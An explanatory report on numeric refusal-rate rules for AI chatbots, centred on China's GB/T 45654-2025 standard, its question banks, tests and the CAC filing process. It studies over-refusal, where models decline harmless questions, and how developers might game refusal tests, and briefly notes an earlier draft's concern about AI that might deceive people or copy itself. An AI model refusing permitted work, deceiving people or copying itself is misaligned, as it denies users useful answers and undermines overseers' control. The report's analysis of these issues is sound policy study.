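# Numeric Refusal-Rate Requirements for AI Models: What They Demand and How They Change Behaviour

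## What is a refusal rate, and why would a regulator set one?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, decline some requests. These may include requests for bomb-making instructions, questions about banned political subjects, and harmless questions that resemble either. A model's refusal rate is the share of a given set of requests that it declines. Researchers use this rate to compare models, and a regulator can also make approval depend on it. Under China's standard for public generative AI services, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of one set of test questions and at most 5 percent of another.

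A refusal rate means little unless we know which requests the model was tested on. A model that declines 90 percent of requests is fairly well guarded if they are for bomb-making instructions, but broken if they are for recipes.

### What counts as a refusal

The clearest refusal is a reply that opens with an apology and a statement that the model cannot help. Many replies are harder to classify. A model can partially refuse, by carrying out part of a request and declining the rest, or deflect, by changing the subject or reciting an official position without explicitly declining.

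*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to these differences, sets out five types of reply: direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. Partial compliance means giving general information that nobody could act on, without any refusal wording, so that the user has the impression of an answer. For its user study, the paper treats everything short of full compliance as a type of refusal, though another researcher could reasonably classify these replies differently.

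*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) judged replies by what the model did and ignored what it announced, since models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or the reverse. The study put 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. The models complied fully in 17 percent of cases and partly in 4 percent. They replied without doing what the user wanted in 77 percent, and a safety filter blocked the request in the remaining 2 percent. About one in ten of the non-compliant replies contained no open refusal, so counting only open refusals would have missed them.

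The counting rule can matter much more on political subjects. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that hedged replies giving only part of the requested help made up 22.0 percent of answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2.2 percent in English. Among Chinese-developed models, requests about China drew 18.4 percentage points of extra refusals when only open refusals counted, and 32.3 points when hedged replies from the same set of answers counted too.

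The counting method can determine what counts as a refusal without anyone noticing. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle both text and images, searches the first 20 characters of a reply for phrases such as "sorry" and "i cannot". This works when refusals follow a formula, as a manual check confirmed for the models in that test, but it would count a smooth change of subject as an answer. Li and colleagues instead used a second language model to classify whether each reply complied, and its classifications matched human ones in 95 cases out of 100.

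### Where refusals come from

Several layers of a chatbot can produce a refusal, and two of them are inside the model. A new model has learned only to continue text, so developers train it further to behave as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it example requests with the replies they want, including some refusals, which makes similar replies more probable. In preference training, human raters or another model compare alternative replies to the same request, and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer. If raters reliably prefer a refusal to a recipe for nerve gas, the model learns to refuse requests for one and, less predictably, other requests that look similar.

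The other layers are outside the model. A classifier, often called a guard model or guardrail, is a separate program that reads the user's request or the draft reply and estimates whether it is unsafe. If it finds a problem, the service substitutes a fixed message or returns an error. A keyword filter is cruder and blocks any text containing a listed word, whatever the sentence means. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. A filter with "kill" on its list would block the question. Safety-trained models can also refuse harmless questions like this one, and the paper reports that stronger safety training often makes such refusals more common.

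Outsiders see only the final reply and have to guess which layer wrote it. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examined 14 models' descriptions of political figures and sorted refusals by their form. An error message, or an identical sentence in reply to many different questions, suggests a guardrail. A refusal in fresh words suggests the model's own training, and because models choose words partly at random, such a refusal may appear on one attempt and not on the next. Noels and colleagues acknowledge that these are assumptions about parts of the system they cannot see. A refusal rate counts refusals from all the layers together, so two services can have the same rate even if one has a model that often refuses and the other has a model that rarely refuses behind a strict filter.

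### Two errors and one cut-off

A model can err by answering a question it should have refused or by refusing one it should have answered, which is called over-refusal. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measure these errors separately. The over-refusal rate is the probability that a model refuses when given a harmless prompt, and the harmful compliance rate is the probability that it produces unsafe output when given a harmful one. A harmless reply to a harmful prompt therefore counts as safe even if the model did not refuse, so these measures accommodate models trained to answer safely instead of declining.

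The trade-off between the two errors is easy to see in a classifier with an adjustable setting. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model that gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100. The operator picks a cut-off, and the system treats any text scoring at or above it as unsafe. The paper suggests 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. The table below uses those cut-offs, but its error figures are invented for illustration. It assumes 1,000 questions that the system should refuse and 1,000 that it should answer.

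| Cut-off | Should-refuse questions answered | Should-answer questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (refuse everything) | 0 (0%) | 1,000 (100%) |
| 20 | 10 (1%) | 150 (15%) |
| 40 | 40 (4%) | 40 (4%) |
| 60 | 130 (13%) | 10 (1%) |
| Above 100 (refuse nothing) | 1,000 (100%) | 0 (0%) |

Each step down the table lowers one error and raises the other, because the two groups' scores overlap. A history student's question about poison gas and a poisoner's carefully worded question may both score 45, so any cut-off would refuse both or answer both.

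Refusals that come from inside a model behave in much the same way. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that artificially strengthened patterns of internal activity linked to refusing. The model refused more harmful prompts, but also more harmless ones. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at moderate strengths and closed as the strength increased, until the model refused nearly everything.

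Studies that compare different models disagree on whether the two error rates, over-refusal and harmful compliance, are linked. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between them across 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), many of them from older generations. On one set of test prompts, the small model Qwen-2.5-7B had an over-refusal rate of 0.80 percent and a harmful compliance rate of 0.16 percent. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both, refusing 40.70 percent of harmless prompts and producing unsafe output for 11.70 percent of harmful ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a strong rank correlation of 0.836, meaning that models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless questions close to a forbidden subject. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98 to 99 percent on safety but gave substantive answers to only 78 to 84 percent of those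 harmless questions.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from measurement. Several models in the first study produced almost no harmful output, which left little variation to correlate with anything, and the studies used different questions. The results are also compatible, because making a given model stricter moves it along its trade-off, while its skill at telling the two kinds of question apart determines how good that trade-off is.

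A rule with only one limit is weak. If a regulator required only a refusal rate of at least 95 percent on should-refuse questions, a program that refused every question would score 100 percent. No company could sell such a product, but developers could still raise their scores by refusing every doubtful case, and the scores would not count the users who lost a useful answer.

A second limit, allowing the model to refuse at most 5 percent of should-answer questions, rules out that approach. Of the settings in the table, only the cut-off of 40 satisfies both limits. With a cruder classifier, a cut-off of 40 might result in the model answering 8 percent of the should-refuse questions and refusing 12 percent of the should-answer ones. Lowering the cut-off would increase the wrong refusals and raising it would increase the wrong answers, so no setting would meet both limits. The developer would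 have to build a system that separates the two kinds of question better.

American rules on medicine packaging have the same two-sided form. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) requires child-resistant effectiveness of at least 85 percent before a demonstration of how to open the package and 80 percent after it, and the pass mark for older adults is 90 percent, according to the trade association CHPA (2025). In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese writes that adults also struggled with the first child-resistant containers and left them open, which put children at greater risk. Coglianese describes the early standard as covering child resistance alone, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) replaced an existing adult test. The old test used a panel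 of 100 people aged 18 to 45, which left out the people most likely to struggle with the lid, and the new one used 100 people aged 50 to 70. A should-answer test made up of easy questions would have the same defect as the old panel.

### A number or some other kind of rule

Requiring a numeric refusal rate is one of several ways to regulate a model's answers. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) distinguishes design standards, which prescribe how a firm must do something, from performance standards, which prescribe a result and leave the method to the firm. A loose performance standard might require a railway to keep trackside vegetation from becoming a fire hazard, while a tight one might require it to keep vegetation at least three feet from the track. A required refusal rate is a tight performance standard, which the developer can meet through training,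 filters or both.

A regulator could set a looser rule than a numeric refusal rate, such as a general duty. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives the example of a principle that the most advanced AI systems should be safe and secure. A regulator could also require a process. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes management-based regulation, under which a firm must assess the risks it creates and draw up its own plan for handling them. Or the law could require developers only to publish their refusal and over-refusal rates, leaving customers, journalists and competitors to draw their own conclusions.

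Compared with these, a number is attractive largely for practical reasons. A developer can find out before launch whether its model passes. An official can compare two services on one scale, and once someone has sorted the replies, checking the result only requires counting. A general duty leaves both sides unsure what it requires until a dispute arises, and under a process rule a developer can write an impressive plan and still produce a bad model. Coglianese and colleagues add that performance standards let firms look for the cheapest method, and that such standards accommodate new technology better than rules that name a particular technique.

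Performance standards require someone to measure the performance, which can be difficult. Coglianese and colleagues report that such standards work most easily where a regulator can observe the result directly, as with a smokestack monitor, and less easily where it has to predict the result. A refusal test before launch is partly a prediction, because it uses replies to a sample of questions to estimate how the model will reply to the millions of different questions that users will later ask.

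A refusal rate also looks more exact than the judgements it is based on. Ding and colleagues point out that X permits consensual adult content that some Reddit communities forbid, so whether a text is safe can depend on where it appears. In their own test set, which used written scoring guides and trained annotators, a language model's proposed labels for user prompts matched the human labels only 69.9 percent of the time. A simple rate also ignores severity, so an answer that explains how to make a nerve agent counts as one failure, the same as an answer that repeats a mild insult.

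A target also affects the people who have to meet it. Coglianese warns of "teaching to the test", where firms satisfy the letter of a standard at the expense of its purpose, and of tunnel vision, where they reach the required goal by sacrificing an unwritten one. Two older maxims apply more generally. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a paper first given at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the sake of control. This became known as Goodhart's law. Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the same period, holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the activity it monitors.

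Goodhart's law was originally about monetary policy. Central banks had targeted the measures of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily, and the link to income then broke down worst for those measures. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the phrase's origin, calls it "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, so it is better read as a warning than as a measured effect.

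Campbell's law covers damage to the measured activity as well as to the figure. In one of Campbell's cases, police forces were under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. A burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, possibly including some that other people had committed. Similarly, a model might become less useful or less candid in the course of passing a refusal test. According to the account of Goodhart's law, authorities that have set a target often want to show that firms are meeting it, and may overlook manipulation to claim a success.

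## What exactly does the Chinese standard require?

The two pass marks come from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It covers refusals in one sentence of the main text and a few paragraphs of an appendix. The rest deals with other matters, such as where developers get their training data and how users can complain.

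### The refusal clause and the 31 risks

Clause 5.2 covers model output. Its only numeric requirement is that at least 90 percent of the output be free of a list of risks. It also requires developers to work on accuracy and usefulness, and to label generated images and videos. The clause sets no refusal rate, but it says a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out "illegal and unhealthy information", and must answer all others.

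Read literally, this is stricter than the pass marks because it allows no wrong refusals or wrong answers. With the word "obviously", it also favours answering in doubtful cases, such as the history student's question about poison gas.

"Illegal and unhealthy information" is an established term in Chinese internet regulation. Here it mainly means content that carries any of 29 risks in Appendix A. The other two of the appendix's 31 risks apply only to sensitive services such as medical advice.

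| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Minimum per risk in the content bank | Minimum per risk in the should-refuse bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, violence or pornography, spreading false and harmful information | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, occupation or health | 50 | 20 |
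| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 | None |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Harming health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 | None |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful content | 20 | None |

The should-refuse bank has to cover only the 17 risks under socialist core values and discrimination, so the clause covers more than the test does. For example, a question that obviously seeks a company's trade secrets falls under the clause, but a developer can leave such questions out of the bank.

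Developers outside China also train models to avoid much of the content on this list, including pornography, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Other entries protect the state, such as the one on harming the national image. No entry names weapons or malware, so a request for bomb-making instructions would have to come under terrorism, violence or a catch-all entry for content that the law prohibits.

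### What goes into the two banks

Appendix B sets out how to test a model, starting with the question banks. The should-refuse bank needs at least 500 questions, with at least 20 on each of the 17 risks. Those minimums account for 340 questions, and whoever builds the bank can divide the other 160 among the risks as they choose. Questions on the eight core-values risks could therefore make up anywhere from 32 to 64 percent of a 500-question bank.

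The should-answer bank also needs at least 500 questions. It must cover nine topics about China: its political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs (people honoured for dying for the country). It must also cover gender, age, occupation and health. At 20 questions each, these 13 topics account for 260 questions and leave 240 unassigned.

The standard gives no sample questions, but some invented ones show the difference. The should-refuse bank might contain these:

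- Write a job advertisement explaining why nobody over 40 is worth hiring.
- Write a post urging landlords to turn away tenants from one particular province.
- Write a fake news report that a city's tap water is poisoned.

The should-answer bank might contain these:

- At what age do people in China usually retire?
- Which provinces does the Yellow River flow through?
- What does the National People's Congress do?

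Both question banks cover age, gender, health, ethnicity and belief. A filter that blocked every question mentioning age would do well on the should-refuse bank and badly on the should-answer bank, so the overlap rewards a model that can tell a request for prejudice from a request for facts. The size of that reward depends on how hard the questions are, and the standard sets no level of difficulty. A developer could fill the should-answer bank with questions about rivers and festivals and still meet every minimum.

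The standard also does not settle which question bank a disputed question belongs in. Chinese history is a should-answer topic, but someone building a bank could class a question about the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 as harming the national image. The refusal clause helps little, because a plain question about what happened on a certain date is not obviously extreme.

Both banks must cover every type of output the service generates and every language it supports. The official Chinese text, *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), also calls for an update at least once a month, apparently to both banks, since it uses the same term that heads the rules for both. Officials may ask for far more than the minimums. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that companies had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions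 their model would decline, in a passage quoted by Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*.

The appendix does not forbid developers to train their models on the question banks. Clause 5.1 even suggests building a bank of questions that provoke risky output, using it to improve the model and then retesting it. This is ordinary engineering practice, but if the same questions appear in the formal test, the score will partly reflect the model's familiarity with them.

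### The exception for specialised models

A model built for one field may not need to cover topics such as heroic martyrs or local customs. Its developer can leave those topics out of the should-answer bank, but must then include them in the should-refuse bank.

Suppose a company offers a mathematics tutor that does not cover history. The tutor should refuse the question "Who was the first emperor of China?", although a general chatbot should answer it. The question is harmless, and only the declared purpose of the product differs.

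The exception is sensible because a tutor that stays on its subject is easier to check and less likely to give poor answers on other subjects. But it also gives developers an easy way to avoid the hardest part of the test, which is telling a fair question about China's political system from a subversive one. They can have the model refuse every question about politics. The standard does not define how narrow a model must be to qualify, or set a number of questions for each topic that moves.

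The exception is also hard to reconcile with clause 5.2, which requires a model to answer every question that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to draw out illegal content. It makes scores harder to compare, too. A 95 percent refusal rate for a general chatbot reflects how it handles subversion, pornography and prejudice, but the same rate for the tutor may partly reflect how it handles questions about emperors.

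### How the refusal test works

An assessor draws at least 300 questions at random from each bank, asks the model each one, and checks by hand whether it refused. With samples of exactly 300, the model must refuse at least 285 of the should-refuse questions and at most 15 of the should-answer ones. A service that misses either threshold is non-compliant on all of "model output safety", which also covers the content test and image labelling.

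The standard does not define a refusal. Its appendix requires written procedures and criteria for recognising each of the 31 risks in the separate content test, but not for recognising refusals. The person checking the replies therefore has to decide whether a deflection counts as one. As the figures on hedged replies in the previous section showed, that decision can shift the measured refusal rate on political questions by more than ten percentage points, over twice the 5 points of slack in either pass mark.

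A generous checker could even count an official line as a refusal when the question should be refused, because the model did not do what the user wanted, and as an answer when the question should be answered, because the model said something on the subject. A model that deflected every political question this way could then do well on the political questions in both samples.

The standard is also unclear about filters. It defines "model-generated content" as the model's output before any further processing, so the 90 percent requirement seems to apply to the model without a filter on its replies. The refusal thresholds apply to "the model's refusal rate", but no note explains whether a fixed message from an outside filter counts as a refusal.

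### The separate content test

The 2,000-question test uses a third bank, which covers all 31 risks. The minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 questions, and the developer can choose the subjects of the other 870. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese media and technology, describes this bank as a form of red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a system into bad behaviour to find its weaknesses.

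Assessors sample at least 1,000 of these questions and check the replies by hand. They also take a sample of at least 1,000 and check the replies automatically, using keywords or a classifier. In each case the qualified rate, which is the share of replies that contain none of the 31 risks, must be at least 90 percent.

| | Should-refuse test | Should-answer test | Content test |
|---|---|---|---|
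| Minimum size of bank | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Minimum sample | 300, checked by people | 300, checked by people | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software |
| What the assessor counts | Refusals | Refusals | Replies free of all 31 risks |
| Pass mark | At least 95% | At most 5% | At least 90% in each check |

A model can pass the content test either by refusing or by giving a safe answer. If a user asks whether people from a certain province make bad tenants, the model can refuse, or it can reply that where people come from doesn't predict how they treat a flat. Both replies pass because neither contains any of the listed risks. A model that refused every question would also pass this test.

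The 95 percent minimum refusal rate applies only to the should-refuse sample. A model could pass the content test without refusing anything, provided its answers were harmless. Press reports have often blurred the standard's tests together. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes a single test in which models must handle 2,000 questions correctly and refuse at least 95 percent of politically sensitive prompts. A reader could easily conclude that a model has to refuse 1,900 of the 2,000 questions.

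The 5 percent limit on refusals applies only to the should-answer sample, not to all questions, though some press reports stated it more broadly. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that models should not reject "more than 5 per cent of the questions put to them", a passage quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* gave the same limit for questions in the safety tests. Across two samples of 300, a model that passes must refuse between 285 and 315 of the 600 questions, or about half, so a model that refused only 5 percent of them would fall far short.

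### How the numbers moved between versions

The text went through four public versions. TC260, the technical committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, released the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), on 11 October 2023. It released the finished document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), on 29 February 2024 as TC260-003, which was a technical document and not yet a national standard. A draft national standard based on it, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), came out on 17 May 2024, and the final text followed in April 2025.

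| Version | 95% and 5% pass marks | 90% qualified rate | Specialised-model exception | Monthly update of refusal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, October 2023 | Main text | Main text | No | No |
| TC260-003, February 2024 | Main text | Main text | Yes | Yes |
| Draft national standard, May 2024 | Appendix "for reference" | Appendix "for reference" | Yes | Yes |
| GB/T 45654-2025, April 2025 | Appendix "for reference" | Main text and appendix | Yes | Yes |

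All four versions have the same two pass marks, samples of 300, banks of 500 and minimum of 20 questions per risk or topic, although the legal weight of these figures has changed.

The first two versions worded the pass marks with "shall", which made them requirements. TC260-003 distinguished these from provisions worded with "should", which did not affect the overall result of an assessment. The "should" provisions included the monthly question update and some of the minimum bank sizes. A developer that updated its questions every two months could therefore still fully meet the requirements.

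Under TC260-003 too, a service could fall short of a firm requirement without necessarily being disqualified. The developer had to mark the provision as not met and explain why. If it had tried and failed, it also had to describe how it planned to meet the requirement later. The overall conclusion was then that the service partially met the requirements, and the regulator decided how to respond.

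The May 2024 draft moved all the test figures into an appendix marked "for reference". In Chinese standards, normative appendices contain requirements, while informative ones only offer guidance. The Chinese text of the final standard labels both of its appendices informative, including the list of 31 risks, which was normative in TC260-003.

The final version moved the 90 percent qualified rate back to the main text, with a note pointing to the appendix for the test method. It left the refusal thresholds in the appendix, and the refusal clause has no such note. None of the versions explains why the two rates are treated differently. Part of the reason may be that a fixed refusal rate makes sense only for a particular set of questions, and each developer can build its own set. But the same is true of the qualified rate, so this can't fully explain the difference.

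TC260-003 also asked developers to pay attention to the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, and to AI that might deceive people or copy itself. It included no test for these concerns, and both later versions omit the passage.

### A recommended standard with a role in filing

The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, not mandatory. PAI's *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)*, an entry in an online tracker of AI rules, classes it as guidance. That status is one reason to doubt that the pass marks bind anyone. Another is that the figures are in a part of the standard that is only for reference.

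The filing system gives them more force than this suggests. China's Interim Measures on generative AI, a binding regulation from 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the CAC before the launch of any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The standard focuses on those same services, and its introduction lists support for filing, testing and evaluation among its purposes. It is also meant as a reference for regulators and outside testing firms. Ignoring the standard does not in itself break the law, but a company still has to get its service accepted, and the officials who decide can consult it.

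TC260-003 made the connection more explicit. Developers filing a service were supposed to assess it using the document's methods and submit a report. If the company did the assessment itself, at least three responsible people had to sign the report. The final standard leaves out these instructions, so how much the pass marks matter now depends mainly on how officials use them.

CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre that translated all four versions, questions how closely companies will follow China's generative AI standards while rushing to release new models. That doubt seems stronger for the rules on training data, which outsiders can rarely inspect, than for the rules on refusals, which an official can check by asking the chatbot questions.

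Many of the companies being tested also helped to write the standard. It names 41 drafting organisations, and more than half are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant, iFlytek, MiniMax, 01.AI and DeepSeek. The others are mostly universities and state bodies, among them the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Companies know what their models can do, so their involvement may have kept the requirements achievable, or even undemanding, although the published texts do not record who proposed which figure. However, DeepSeek is not among the drafters of TC260-003, which already contained both pass marks.

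## Who asks the questions, and what happens to a service that fails?

A developer that wants to launch a chatbot in China first writes its own question banks, tests its model on them, and sends the banks and the results to a provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Officials there then test the model with their own questions. If they are satisfied, the central CAC tests it again. A developer whose service does badly adjusts it and resubmits it.

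In January 2026, 崔, 范 and colleagues detailed how these steps are supposed to work in *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a compliance guide for companies. The best account of how filing has gone in practice is an older piece, *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Its author, Bit Wise, is a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics.

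### The company's own test

A company must file a public service even if it has only fine-tuned a model that another company has already filed. A product that calls a filed model without changing it can go through a lighter procedure that requires no safety assessment report.

崔 and colleagues suggest about five months of preparation. In the first month, the company cleans its data and writes questions the model should refuse. It then spends two months training the model and testing how well the model refuses without outside help, and two more adding blocking rules to cover the model's weaknesses. A company on this schedule has those questions before training begins, so it could easily train on them.

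The company then submits six documents: an application form, a safety assessment report, a user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The form has an entry for the model's refusal rate. The guide recommends at least 10,000 blocked keywords, and some provinces ask for more.

Companies grade these tests themselves. The standard lets them hire an outside firm, but industry insiders said essentially none had, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the May 2024 draft. The explainer also cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies could hide non-compliant training data from regulators. Inventing a refusal rate would be riskier, because officials will then question the model themselves. The January 2026 guide lists assessment reports that are empty or contradict the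 facts among companies' common mistakes, and warns that authorities may treat a filing obtained with false documents as a serious violation.

### The officials' tests

In July 2024 the Financial Times reported, in a passage that Language Log quotes, that ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI had to take part in a government review of their models. Davies (2024) summarised the report for Euronews in *Communist AI?* and wrote that the models had to answer questions on sensitive political topics and on President Xi Jinping.

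The company gives officials accounts on the unreleased service so that they can test it. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the office approves, the central CAC brings in experts, consults other authorities (including those for industry and the police), and runs another technical test. A service that passes gets a filing number and a place on a public list.

Guangdong asks for 20 accounts, ten with the safety checks switched on and ten with no filtering. Officials can use the unfiltered accounts to see what the model writes when no separate program blocks it. The standard does not specify whether a filter's fixed message counts as a refusal, but in Guangdong at least, a developer cannot rely on a filter to hide a model that answers everything.

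Outsiders know little about what the officials ask. Bit Wise found no official description of the tests, although everyone interviewed expected them to focus on content. Some of the lawyers said the CAC had passed the testing to outside agencies, which they did not name. The official tests may differ from those in the standard, so a model that refuses 95 percent of its developer's should-refuse questions could still do badly on the officials' questions.

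Procedures also differ between provinces, as 崔 and colleagues describe:

- In Beijing, a company telephones the office, fills in a preliminary form and waits in a queue for an on-site test. Only after passing does it receive the main application form.
- Guangdong also starts with an on-site test, and expects two or three product, compliance and engineering staff to attend.
- Zhejiang accepts an informal submission first and comments on it before the company sends in the stamped version.
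- In Jiangsu the company prepares everything and submits it at once.

The lawyers interviewed in 2024 disagreed about whether provincial offices ran their own tests or only forwarded documents to Beijing, and about whether companies or officials started the process. The process was somewhat clearer by January 2026. Either companies or officials could start a filing, and all five provinces that the guide describes tested models themselves.

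### Safety margins and preparation agencies

Companies cannot see the officials' questions, so they have good reason to aim higher than the published figures. Bit Wise reports that NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells content-compliance services, advised developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent on should-refuse questions, two points above the pass mark. NetEase also recommended a main question bank of at least 5,000 to 10,000 questions, though the standard requires only 2,000. It said provincial offices often demanded more than the standard did.

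This advice dates from the period of the May 2024 draft, and NetEase had a commercial interest in making the test sound hard. But its range matches the one in the Wall Street Journal's July 2024 report, although the Journal was describing should-refuse questions and NetEase the content bank. The match makes it more likely that some officials asked for banks of that size.

By the end of 2025 other firms were selling help too. *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Indian newspaper Mint, describes an ideological test that chatbots must pass before public release. *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (9to5Mac, 2025) quotes a passage from the Journal's report saying that the test had produced "a cottage industry of specialized agencies" that help companies pass, much as tutors prepare American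 students for the SAT university entrance exam. The Journal attributed this to people familiar with the matter.

An agency could find the kinds of question a model handles badly and help the developer correct its responses, which would improve the service for users. Or it could collect the questions officials had put to earlier clients and prepare the next client's model for them. An agency with many clients would gradually learn much of what officials ask, even if the CAC never published a question. The Journal's comparison with the SAT fits either method.

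The 9to5Mac article was about Apple's AI features, which use an Alibaba model in China. Apple Intelligence has since completed filing for use on iPads and laptops as well, according to a headline of 9 November 2026 listed beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### What happens to a service that does not pass

One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that it was not really possible to fail. A company whose model does badly adjusts it and tries again, sometimes through several rounds of fine-tuning, until the CAC is satisfied. This might take some companies a long time.

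The 2026 guide describes much the same procedure. If a provincial office finds problems, it sends comments, and the company corrects its documents or its model and resubmits. A rejection by the central CAC is more serious because the company then has to file again. For most companies, the penalty for a poor result is therefore delay, which can still be expensive when competitors release new models every few months.

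The CAC announces only the services it accepts, so no one outside it can calculate a pass rate. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models and that about 45 percent had completed filing. The other 55 percent had not necessarily failed, since academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

Companies that pass can also receive local subsidies, and 崔 and colleagues list dozens of these for filed models. Beijing's economic and technological development area pays a company 1 million yuan for a new filing, and Hangzhou pays up to 500,000 yuan, depending partly on what the company spent evaluating its model. These local governments have a reason to want local companies to pass, but the CAC makes the decision.

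### Registration or licensing?

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy have described filing differently. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators treated the process more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The difference determines whether a company would only have to report its refusal rates or whether officials can keep a service off the market for missing the required rates.

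Part of the disagreement may arise because two systems exist side by side. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what users see in a feed, required companies to report an algorithm within ten working days of starting the service. Lawyers described this registration to Bit Wise as largely a formality. The 2023 rules on generative AI refer to the same procedure, but in practice the CAC added a second, much harder one for public generative services, with tests before launch.

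Sheehan's description fits the evidence better for that second procedure. Officials test the model before the public can use it and can send it back as often as they like. Authorities have also taken down services that launched without completing the process (see the cases below). Even the lighter procedure for products that call a filed model includes a test by the provincial office.

The best counterargument is the number of services that are accepted. The table gives the totals at three dates, from Bit Wise's article, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice of accepted services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

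| Date | Services filed | Products accepted under the lighter procedure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | Not given | Bit Wise |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

The CAC accepted 446 filings in 2025 and 497 in the first ten months of 2026. In September and October 2026 it accepted 133, or about two a day. In 2024 a lawyer said that the agency was struggling with the volume and was considering thorough checks only for high-risk models. Since then it has either become much faster at testing or started to test many services less closely, and it's impossible to tell which from the totals. The CAC could still be strict while approving two services a day, but its officials would need a great many hours to question each model at length.

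### Sanctions and checks after launch

The legal penalties are mainly for launching without filing. Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, authorities first apply any penalty in broader laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws provide none, officials can warn a company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The police and the courts can take over where the conduct breaks public security or criminal law.

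Much of the recent enforcement belongs to "Clear and Bright", the CAC's long-running series of internet clean-up campaigns, which turned to the misuse of AI in 2025. 崔 and colleagues describe three cases from that year:

- In Jiangsu, officials found 50 websites and 42 apps offering generative AI without the required filing or registration, and gave them a deadline to comply.
- In Shanghai, a follow-up inspection found that three websites had put AI features back online after officials had ordered them removed. The city's CAC office opened penalty cases against all three, the first time it had used the Interim Measures in this way.
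- In Zhejiang, an app that swapped faces in photographs and videos had launched without a safety assessment, and app stores no longer offer it after officials had it taken down.

None of these cases was about a refusal rate. They show that authorities enforce the duty to file, which gives the tests their force, but not how strictly officials apply the pass marks to companies that do file.

Authorities also police AI output. In three months of an enforcement campaign, they removed 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content that they considered illegal or harmful, Woo reports. This gives developers another reason for caution, because an answer the model should have refused to give can spread online and attract officials' attention long after the test, while a needless refusal leaves them nothing to remove. Woo also reports that the authorities do not want to regulate so heavily that Chinese AI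 falls behind, which gives them a reason to care about over-refusal too.

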